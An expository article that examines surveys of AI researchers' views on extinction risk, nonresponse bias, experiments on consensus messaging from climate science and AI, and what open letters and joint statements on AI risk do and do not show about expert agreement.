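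A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, has a similar problem. In its March 2025 report, 77% of 475 respondents preferred designing AI "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to pursuing AGI directly. Few researchers would reject an acceptable level of risk, so the question was almost certain to produce a large majority.

In the AAAI survey's better-known result, about 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about only one route to AGI, though the result can be read as agreement that AGI is far away. A researcher who expects a new method next year could have given the same answer. O'Donovan and colleagues report that in UCL's mid-2024 survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so even those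 who agreed may have had different machines in mind.

### Who answered and who did not

Response bias occurs when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. Both teams heard from only a small share of the researchers they invited. UCL emailed 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 completed it. The team analysed 4,260 responses. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share of invited authors who started the survey. Completed surveys were 5.3% of invitations and analysed ones were 4.3%, which Grace quotes as "4%" when she compares the two projects.

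AI Impacts reports a response rate of 15%, which counts everyone who answered at least one question and excludes email addresses that did not work. Counting only completed surveys, as a share of all invitations, the rate was 13%, still more than twice UCL's. AI Impacts paid people $50 for about 16 minutes, while UCL paid nothing.

Grace's higher response rate is a smaller advantage than she suggests. The error from nonresponse in a percentage equals the share of people who did not answer, multiplied by the difference in opinion between those who answered and those who did not. If that difference is 10 percentage points, the error is 8.5 points at a response rate of 15% and about 9.5 points at 5.3%. Whether nonrespondents hold different views matters far more, and neither team could ask them.

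A modest difference between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to lower AI Impacts' best-known number, the median 5% chance that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. In the survey, 58% of respondents put the chance at 5% or more. If only 48% of non-respondents would have done the same, the share among all invited researchers would be just under half, and the median would fall below 5%. The difference would have to be much larger to bring the median close to zero.

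AI Impacts has several reasons to think that the difference is small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have decided to take part because of their views on extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered one finished the survey. If the topic of extinction drove sceptics away, more of them should have left when they reached it.

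Some researchers declined to take part because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents to its 2024 survey why they hadn't taken part, two of the 12 who replied said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people are far too few to show how common this is. Grace thinks AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part. Sceptics declining and safety researchers taking part more often would both make the field look more alarmed than it is.

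Her best evidence against a large bias comes from people who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as the whole group's. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey to promote their view of it, so campaigners cannot have produced the 5% on their own. But if researchers who have hardly thought about extinction give the same median as the whole group, the 5% may be representative of the field and still be a poor guide to the danger.

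The appendix to Grace and colleagues' paper gives confusing figures for people who had thought more about the subject. In one table, 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Another table puts the median for people who had thought more at 5%, which is impossible if the two groups are the same. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the 38% for the whole sample, because it would mean that almost nobody who had thought a moderate amount gave such a high estimate. The answers to a separate question about extinction are more believable, with a median of 9% for those who had thought more and 5% for those who had thought less.

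AI Impacts also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of people in industry was 61% as high among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as high. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had guessed that busy senior people would ignore the invitation, as she had. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general.

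But their absence hardly affected the results. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among those with at least twenty years in their field, the share was 48%. Researchers who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was higher, at 10%, so more answers from them would have made the results slightly more pessimistic.

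UCL published no comparison like this. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection and note that the survey was available only in English. An invitation from a department that studies science and society may have appealed most to researchers who care about AI's present effects on society, which would lower the share who named extinction. This is a guess, but it is no more speculative than the suspicion that AI Impacts attracts people who fear extinction.

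### The dispute over AI Impacts' questions

Critics of AI Impacts object to its questions even more than to its sample. Dietterich complained that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. But the three questions about extinction did not include this assumption, and respondents gave lower estimates for the question that did.

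Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invites "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. More detail might make the answers more meaningful but would not necessarily lower them, since adding just the words about human inability to control AI raised them.

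O'Donovan and colleagues make a broader criticism, arguing that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special insight into the future, and that asking for probabilities hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas of risk. The complaint about other risks goes too far, because AI Impacts also asked about misinformation, inequality, biased systems and authoritarian rule, and 115 people added a concern of their own. But Grace and colleagues grant that their respondents are not expert forecasters. They call the responses educated guesses and take the strong influence of wording as evidence against the answers' accuracy.

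Grace defends the guesses on the grounds that they correct a mistaken assumption. Many people used to think that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public not to worry either. The defence is sound, because a survey can establish what researchers believe without establishing whether they are right. But it does not justify a headline stating that the chance of extinction is 5%.

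Critics also point out that the survey's funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, which has ties to effective altruism. Many members of this movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, regard AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace answers that funding for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias if she wanted to create it.

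That answers a charge of dishonesty, but a more likely problem is that people who already find extinction important will write more questions about it. UCL's team also had convictions. Tech Brew (2025) quoted its complaint about "the loud voices of a few powerful people", and asking respondents for a single worry suits that complaint. Either team could get a result that fitted its interests without cheating. AI Impacts published its questions and anonymised data, so outsiders can check what difference its choices made.

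Mitchell also criticized AI Impacts for leaving out conferences on AI ethics, such as the one on fairness and accountability that Pew included. Authors there might well have given lower estimates for extinction and shown more concern about discrimination. Grace had already widened the survey from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023, and respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest. That is some reassurance that leaving out other technical conferences didn't skew the results, but it is weak evidence about what ethicists think.

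### Researchers who see both high risks and high benefits

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) asked 2,352 scientists separately about AI's risks and benefits, then used a statistical method to group those with similar patterns of answers. In their survey, 40.9% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the resulting profiles and compare them with the public's.

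| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The ambivalent scientists are the largest group, and only 20.6% of all the scientists were simply positive. If the two samples are at all alike, most of UCL's 87% probably had serious reservations.

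In AI Impacts' 2023 data, 48% of the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The data also show that 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A journalist could have used that figure to write that AI researchers dismiss the fears, while others used the same survey to report a 5% chance of doom.

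### Whether researchers want AI to slow down

In November 2026, news of another survey suggested that researchers had become much more alarmed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, only 35% preferred slower progress, while 38% preferred faster progress and 27% the current speed.

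Opinion may well have shifted, but these two figures can't be used to measure the change. AI Impacts asked what speed of *global AI progress* over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. The five speeds they could choose from did not include stopping. Someone who wants better medical AI as soon as possible could prefer faster progress in general and still want to hold back the few most powerful systems.

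A combined figure for "slowing or stopping" also groups people who want a slightly slower pace with people who want a complete halt. In 2023, 5% chose "much slower" and 30% chose "somewhat slower", so most of the total held the milder view. If the same was true in 2026, the majority favored caution rather than a ban. How well the result represents the field also depends on who received the survey and how many of them replied.

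Researchers might well have changed their minds since these surveys. AI Impacts' latest figures here are from October 2023 and UCL's from mid-2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since. By July 2026, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of such companies. Even the AAAI respondents' "current approaches" were those of early 2025 at the latest, so their doubts about scaling may not apply to the methods laboratories use now.

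Earlier surveys don't help much in guessing how opinion on extinction has responded. Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts' respondents moved their forecast for machines that can do every task from 2060 to 2047, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. Researchers can apparently expect powerful AI much sooner without thinking it more dangerous. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog still listed no results in January 2026.

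## What happens when people are told that experts agree or disagree

Few people read surveys of AI researchers. Most people instead hear a sentence about the results, perhaps that most researchers see a serious risk or that experts are divided. Psychologists have tested how such statements affect people's own beliefs for more than a decade, but most of the experiments concern climate change and very few concern AI.

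### The gateway belief model

The main theory in this research is the gateway belief model, which van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) tested in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. In the model, a message first changes how many scientists a person thinks agree. That perceived consensus then affects what the person believes about the subject and how much they worry about it, which in turn affects how much they support action. Perceived consensus is called the "gateway" because the message affects everything else through it.

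In the first half of this chain, *a* is how many points the message adds to perceived consensus, and *b* is how many points each extra point of perceived consensus adds to belief. The effect that passes through perceived consensus, called the indirect effect, is *a* × *b*. If a message raises perceived consensus by 20 points, and each of those points adds 0.2 points to belief, the indirect effect is 20 × 0.2 = 4 points.

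The 2015 experiment had 1,104 American participants. At the start and end of a survey, they estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change and answered questions about their own views. In between, the treatment groups saw a message about the scientific consensus, in forms such as plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor, while the control group saw no such message. The message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group. Each additional point of perceived consensus was associated with a 0.15-point increase, on a scale from 0 to 100, in belief that humans cause climate change. The message's indirect effect on that belief was therefore 12.8 × 0.15 = 1.9 points.

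Support for public action is the last step in the chain, and little of the message's effect reaches it. Multiplying the published coefficients along each route from perceived consensus to support, then adding the results, gives 0.04 points of support for each point of perceived consensus. By this calculation, the whole message raises support by about half a point out of 100. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) acknowledge in *The Gateway Belief Model*, their report on a large replication, that Dan Kahan had questioned whether the model mattered in practice for support for action.

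### Why *b* is harder to establish than *a*

In an experiment like this, researchers randomly choose who sees the message, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. A clear difference in perceived consensus must therefore come from the message. This establishes *a*, and comparing the two groups' beliefs establishes the message's total effect on belief in the same way. But researchers do not randomly assign how much each person's perceived consensus rises. They estimate *b* by comparing people whose perceived consensus rose by different amounts, and those people may differ in other ways too.

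Suppose half the people who see a message trust scientists and the other half are wary of them. These numbers are invented.

| Group | Change in perceived consensus | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 0 |
| Message, trusting half | +30 | +6 |
| Message, wary half | +10 | +2 |
| Message, everyone | +20 | +4 |

The trusting half gained 20 more points of perceived consensus and 4 more points of belief than the wary half. So *b*, the change in belief per point of perceived consensus, seems to be 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2. That makes *a* × *b* equal to 20 × 0.2 = 4 points, which is the message's entire effect on belief, so the gateway belief model appears to fit perfectly.

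The same numbers could arise even if perceived consensus had no effect on belief, meaning the true *b* was zero. Someone who reads that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change learns that the scientists agree and is also reminded that climate change is real. More trusting people may accept both points more readily.

In their replication, van der Linden and colleagues argue that they can draw stronger conclusions about causes because they measured how much each person changed. This addresses one problem, which is that trusting people probably believed more in climate change from the start. But every number in the table above already measures change, and the ambiguity remains. Landrum and Slater write in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research* that researchers disagree, "sometimes vociferously", about how to study the influence of consensus messages.

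A campaigner who just wants to know whether a message works needs only the total effect. The value of *b* matters more for AI, where people get their idea of expert opinion from interviews, debates and headlines, and seldom from a stated percentage. If *b* is close to zero, the public could badly misjudge what AI researchers think with little effect on their own beliefs about AI.

### How large the effects are

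For the replication, van der Linden and colleagues recruited 6,301 Americans and showed half of them a statement that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening. Perceived consensus rose by 16.8 points in this group and 0.6 points in the control group. Support for action, measured on a scale from 1 to 7, rose by 0.11 points in the first group and 0.03 in the control group.

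Other large tests found smaller effects. A meta-analysis combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, and another experiment tested the 97% message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ.

| Outcome | US replication | 43 experiments combined | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
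| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Belief in the facts | 0.14 to 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | – | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | – | no direct effect found |

If people's changes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.88 means that the typical person who saw the message moved further than about 81% of those who did not. For an effect of 0.09, the figure is about 54%, where 50% would mean no effect. The results of the 43 experiments vary so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from a small fall in perceived consensus to a very large rise.

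Part of the large effect on perceived consensus may not reflect a change in belief, because people who have just read "97%" can repeat the number without believing it or give the answer they think the researchers want. Van der Linden and colleagues tried to disguise their purpose with questions about drunk driving and the Apple Watch, and asked about a new Star Wars film after the message as a distraction. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reanalyses two large datasets and defends the view that the messages correct real misperceptions. The changes in worry are much smaller, but they also support this view, because the message contained no number for worry that people could repeat.

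In the American replication, conservatives raised their estimates of the consensus more than liberals did, although some researchers had expected conservatives to reject the message and become more sceptical. But conservatives started at 62% and liberals at 76%, so conservatives' estimates had more room to rise before reaching 97%.

### What agreement suggests about the scientists

A consensus message can also change what people think of the experts. In an experiment reported in *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), 2,545 Americans imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. At each level, participants rated their own belief and how skilled and how biased they thought the scientists on each side were.

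The 847 people in the control group got no information except these percentages. On average, their belief in human-caused climate change rose by 0.24 points for each extra point of consensus. Because only the percentage changed, this is better evidence than the earlier experiments gave that the amount of agreement itself matters. It is still not conclusive, because the percentages were hypothetical and people who answer the same question for five of them may feel that their answers should rise with the number.

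As the consensus grew, participants thought the scientists in the majority were more skilled, but also more biased. Both impressions can make sense, because nearly all the members of a field may agree either because they are good at finding the truth or because they would say the same thing whatever the evidence. In the main sample, changes in the scientists' perceived credibility accounted for about 45% of the effect of consensus on belief, and perceived skill mattered most. The share was 40% and 9% in two further samples, so its real size is uncertain. Researchers also can't randomise these impressions, just as they can't randomise perceived consensus.

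For about a quarter of the control group, belief in climate change fell on average as the hypothetical consensus rose. When it went from 97% to 99%, 54% of people reported a lower belief. Some of these drops are probably noise, because people who answer on a scale from 0 to 100 seldom give the same number twice. But some people may find near-unanimity suspicious.

Orchinik and colleagues also gave some participants a paragraph about the long history of climate science. This raised belief by another 2.4 points, whatever the level of consensus. Agreement seems to persuade people more when they have reason to think the experts know what they are doing.

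### Disagreement and false balance

Apparent disagreement can have the opposite effect, as political strategists have long understood. In 2002, the American strategist Frank Luntz recommended making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue" in the debate about global warming. Van der Linden and colleagues quote him in their 2019 paper and cite experiments in which a consensus message persuaded people less when somebody contested it. Their 2015 paper cites research by Aklin and Urpelainen suggesting that even a little perceived dissent among scientists can reduce public support for environmental policy.

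Logemann, Rode and colleagues tested the gateway belief model in reverse, using data from two earlier experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* that participants saw misinformation, such as a fabricated petition suggesting that thousands of scientists reject human-caused climate change. In the larger experiment, 755 people either saw misinformation or did a neutral task. The misinformation lowered how much scientific agreement people perceived, their belief in human-caused climate change, their worry about it and their willingness to support measures against it.

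All 207 participants in the smaller experiment first saw a consensus message. Some then saw the misinformation, which lowered their perceived consensus and, to a lesser extent, their belief that climate change is happening. It did not significantly affect every belief. Neither experiment's sample was representative of the population, and the larger one leaned liberal and highly educated. Van der Linden, who worked on the study, told Dolan that it is harder to predict which beliefs or emotions will change in response to misinformation than in response to a consensus message.

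People can also misjudge expert opinion without being told anything false. Broadcasters often invite one speaker from each side of a dispute, and viewers may conclude that experts are evenly split. Journalism researchers call this practice false balance when experts are not evenly split. Van der Linden and colleagues cite experiments by Koehler and others in which false balance or misinformation distorted people's perception of expert consensus.

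Orchinik and colleagues' results suggest roughly how much such a debate could lower belief. A viewer who came away thinking that climate scientists were evenly split would underestimate the 97% consensus by 47 points. At 0.24 points of belief per point of consensus, that viewer would believe in human-caused climate change about 11 points less than one who knew the true figure. The real effect may well be smaller, because viewers of a debate have to guess the percentage, whereas Orchinik and colleagues stated it.

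Whether a balanced debate about AI misleads viewers depends on the question. In Field's 2025 survey, 77% of researchers agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so a programme with one speaker for this view and one against would make the field look more divided than it is. On the chance of extinction, however, a viewer who averaged LeCun's near-zero estimate and Hinton's 10% to 20% would get 5% to 10%, close to the conference authors' median, though they might still wrongly think the field is split into two camps.

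Hearing both sides does not always make people more moderate. In March 2026, a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was followed by a two-sided conversation and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after the event. Of those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

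The survey had a self-selected audience and no control group, and it asked people only for their own estimates, so it can't show whether they changed their minds about what experts think. The book may simply have made a stronger impression on people who were new to the subject.

### Consensus messages about AI

Researchers at the University of Maryland, Texas Tech University and Stony Brook University applied the gateway belief model to AI in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, 24 February 2026). The paper reports two preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data.

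Consensus messages raised perceived consensus, which led to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. These beliefs and hope in turn increased support for AI research and people's willingness to raise awareness. The paper extends the model by giving hope the role that worry has in the climate version.

How the messages worked depended on how well people thought scientists can work together, which the researchers call collective scientific efficacy. The messages worked more through beliefs among people who thought scientists were bad at this, and more through hope among people who thought they were good at it. This may be because agreement among scientists can be evidence about AI for anyone, but it gives people hope only if they think the scientists can achieve something together.

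These experiments were about support for socially beneficial AI. They did not test whether hearing that experts fear extinction makes people fear it too, so they are not evidence that it does. If anything, they suggest how researchers' optimism could spread, because the messages made people more favourable towards AI.

The effects were also indirect, so the later steps have the same weakness as *b*. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that an indirect effect can be statistically significant even when the message has no significant effect overall. A significant indirect effect therefore does not by itself show that people who saw the messages ended up more supportive than people who did not.

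### Telling people what experts think about catastrophe

Nobody seems to have asked a large group of people what they think AI researchers believe about extinction, given half of them the true figures, and then checked whether their own estimates changed. The closest experiment is a poll by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, which Grace calls "small and scrappy". They described it in September 2024 in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

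Americans in the poll estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each then read one of eleven arguments and gave a second estimate. One argument was that experts take the risk seriously. A control argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. In the main round, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same.

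The argument from expert opinion was the least effective of the eleven at raising people's estimates. Grace found this striking because people who worry about existential risk constantly appeal to expert opinion in public.

A reader suggested an explanation in a comment on the poll. The argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, but participants' initial estimates were much higher, with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. Someone who starts at 24% and trusts the experts should move down towards 5%. If so, people did learn from the experts, and a figure meant as a warning reassured them.

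This would also fit the first half of the gateway belief model, which predicts that people move towards what they think experts believe, in either direction. Climate campaigners rarely have to think about the direction, because most people underestimate the climate consensus and hearing the true figure moves nearly everyone the same way.

The poll can't establish any of this. If Grace and Young divided the 500 people evenly, only about 45 read each argument, and a few unusual answers could change the ranking. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, than people who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice.

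Another possible explanation is that participants distrusted the experts. In a specialist forum's discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, an earlier article about the same arguments, one reader objected that AI experts had a terrible record of forecasting AI and that their predictions depended heavily on how the question was worded. But the forum's readers know much more about this record than most people do, so the poll's participants may not have had the same reasons.

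The same kind of number could frighten people in other settings. Like Hinton's bus example, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from an aeroplane or a drug. An expert's 10% should alarm people who compare it with the safety of flying, but it may reassure those who compare it with their own guess of 24%. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same expert figure and varying only the comparison.

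An early round of the poll, in which Grace and Young listed counterarguments beneath each argument, may also show how disagreement affects people's estimates. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The counterarguments came last, with no replies, so the order may explain part of the effect. Many of the same participants still called the arguments fairly compelling.

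### Whether the climate results carry over to AI

The 2026 experiments suggest that consensus messages about AI change perceived consensus, as they do for climate change. The later steps are more doubtful when the message is about catastrophe. Climate messages report that nearly all experts accept a finding about something already happening, whereas AI surveys report experts' guesses about the future, which vary widely. Grace and colleagues write that some of the strongest agreement among their respondents was on "how wide-open possibilities for the future appear to be".

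A communicator can choose which part of such a result to call a consensus. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 5% chance, which sounds like a warning, and 62% gave it less than a 10% chance, which sounds fairly reassuring. An experiment that told people only one of these figures would not show how the survey as a whole affects them.

It is also less clear whose agreement counts. A commenter in *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus*, an online discussion of AI and existential risk, argues that AI risk is not yet a field of study the way climate science is. Someone who also doubts that building AI qualifies people to forecast its effects can accept every survey figure and still have little reason to change their mind.

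*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) finds that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believe AI scientists' work is causing unintended consequences. If perceived credibility matters as much as Orchinik and colleagues' main experiment suggests, these negative views could weaken a consensus message about AI. They need not weaken a warning, though, because someone who thinks AI scientists are careless may find it easy to believe them when they say their work is dangerous.

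The same study found that political ideology predicts people's views of AI science less well than their views of climate science. That might make AI an easier subject for consensus messages, but warnings about AI can still divide people politically. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious showed respondents a message saying they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found the message fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. It cited three company leaders and gave no figure for expert agreement, so conservatives may have objected to the leaders themselves.

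The last step in the model, from worry to support for action, may matter less for AI than for climate change. In the climate replication, worry was the best predictor of support for action, but Engagious found that respondents supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Making people more worried about extinction may add little support for rules they already want for other reasons, such as the cost of data centres or the loss of jobs.

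### How well researchers know their own field

Even AI researchers can misjudge what experts in their own field believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents gave their own opinions on controversial questions and predicted how their colleagues would answer. Comparing the predictions with the actual answers shows where researchers misjudged their colleagues' opinions.

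Respondents were split almost exactly in half on the importance of AGI and on whether language models understand language. They greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that scaling (training larger models on more data) could solve real-world problems. They also overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, and underestimated how many valued linguistic structure and work with other disciplines.

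Perhaps supporters of scaling were more visible than doubters, and researchers mistook the most prominent view for the most common one. The survey did not test this. Researchers may also have inferred their colleagues' views from their work, but people can work on larger models because of funding or fashion without expecting those models to solve everything.

The opinions themselves are now mainly of historical interest, because language models have improved a great deal since 2022. But researchers probably misjudge their colleagues' views at least as often as they did then, because the field has grown and each of them knows a smaller share of it. When an AI researcher tells a journalist what most people in the field think, that is one person's impression of the consensus. The same is true of Coxon's account of private fear among senior staff.

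## Open letters and joint statements as evidence of agreement

In September 2016, MIT Technology Review published an article by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, arguing that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. He was answering the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had warned about AI far more capable than people. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes his evidence, a poll with one question. That March, the scientific society AAAI had asked 193 of its fellows when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, and 80 answered. Nobody expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

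Etzioni's poll had not asked about danger. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had treated "more than 25 years" as too far off to matter and concluded that those who chose it, including Russell, were unworried. They wrote that the same results would have supported a headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

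Dafoe and Russell preferred Bostrom's own survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of respondents put the chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at 15% or higher. The question was at least about harm, though "bad" covers much more than existential catastrophe. Dafoe was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, so he was not neutral. Etzioni apologised that November for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but still held that claims about AI risk should rest on data.

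Both sides of this debate also used lists of names. Dafoe and Russell cited Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and other famous scientists who had pointed to the risk. A year earlier, Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* had compiled a "counter-list" of worried researchers because articles kept quoting the same few sceptics, such as Andrew Ng and LeCun. Such lists show that worried and unworried experts exist, but not how many there are of each.

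### What a list of signatures counts

Etzioni's poll was weak, but it showed how many fellows AAAI had asked and how many had chosen each answer. An open letter lists only the people who signed. If 500 of a company's 2,000 researchers sign one, the share who agree with it could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, even assuming that every signer fully agrees. The other 1,500 may disagree, but they may also have missed the letter, feared for their jobs or disliked one phrase.

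AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* made a similar point about public statements in general, which could come from a "loud minority" or reflect views that many other researchers share. The survey results suggested the latter. Nearly half of the researchers wanted more safety research, while 11% thought the field already gave safety too much priority. A letter could not have shown this split, because it lists only people who agree with it.

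*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, shows how unevenly signatories can be spread across companies. A copy from 28 July has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic supplied 47% of the names, although Google is far larger. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, or more of them may just have heard about the statement from a colleague.

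Dividing the signatures by the number of researchers at these companies also wouldn't give the percentage of researchers who signed, because the signatories include recruiters, salespeople and a content producer. The total also depends on the date. The statement's page later showed 1,171 names, while Nolan (2026) gave a higher figure on 29 July in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

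### What the signatories agreed to

Between 2023 and 2026, campaigners and researchers published several documents that people now cite as signs of expert agreement. Three came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The first is a March 2023 letter, which the institute describes in *Statement* (2026). The second is a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which it lists among its open letters. The third is a press release, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI that builds better versions of itself.

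The other three are the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), *Pacing the Frontier*, and a paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

| Document | What it claims or asks for | Who backed it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Anyone could sign; Musk and Bengio did | Stop the race for a while |
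| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Hundreds of researchers and company leaders, plus other public figures | Make it easier to voice the fear |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | About 134,000 people | Prevent superintelligence for now |
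| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI research | 1,171 company employees | Create the option to slow down |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Automating AI research could greatly accelerate AI progress | 22 authors, including Hinton and Bengio | Assess the evidence and advise governments |
| Future of Life Institute release, November 2026 | Experts agree that the rush to self-improving AI will create systems people cannot control | The institute, promoting a separate statement | Criticise Anthropic before it sells shares to the public |

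The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement but had not signed the pause letter two months earlier. They could have shared the concerns in both texts and signed only the extinction statement because the pause letter called for their companies to stop work, while the extinction statement made no specific demands of them. According to the institute, nobody heeded the pause letter.

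The extinction statement is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, deadline or policy. Someone who puts the risk at 50% could sign it, but so could someone who puts it at 0.1%, since even that amounts to eight million expected deaths. The signatures show that these people take extinction seriously, but their estimates of how likely it is could differ widely.

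### Why vague wording attracts signatures

Anyone who accepts a strong statement can also accept a weaker one that follows from it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. If respondents had signed every letter that matched their beliefs, a letter with the 5% threshold would have attracted about one and a half times as many signatures as one with the 10% threshold. A letter stating only that the risk deserves attention would probably have attracted even more, but readers would have learned less about what each person believed.

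The totals in the table can't be used to test this, because the documents had different rules about who could sign. The superintelligence statement calls for a ban but has by far the most signatures, since any member of the public could sign it, while *Pacing the Frontier* was open only to company staff.

The public comments on *Pacing the Frontier* are better evidence, because they show what people who signed the same text believed. One Anthropic employee did not think the current pace of AI development was dangerous yet, while another called it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than people without international rules or a known way to control it. A Meta data scientist thought good outcomes were the most likely. An OpenAI researcher feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. A Google scientist warned that trying to slow AI could do more harm than good, but wanted any attempt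 to be planned in advance instead of improvised in a crisis.

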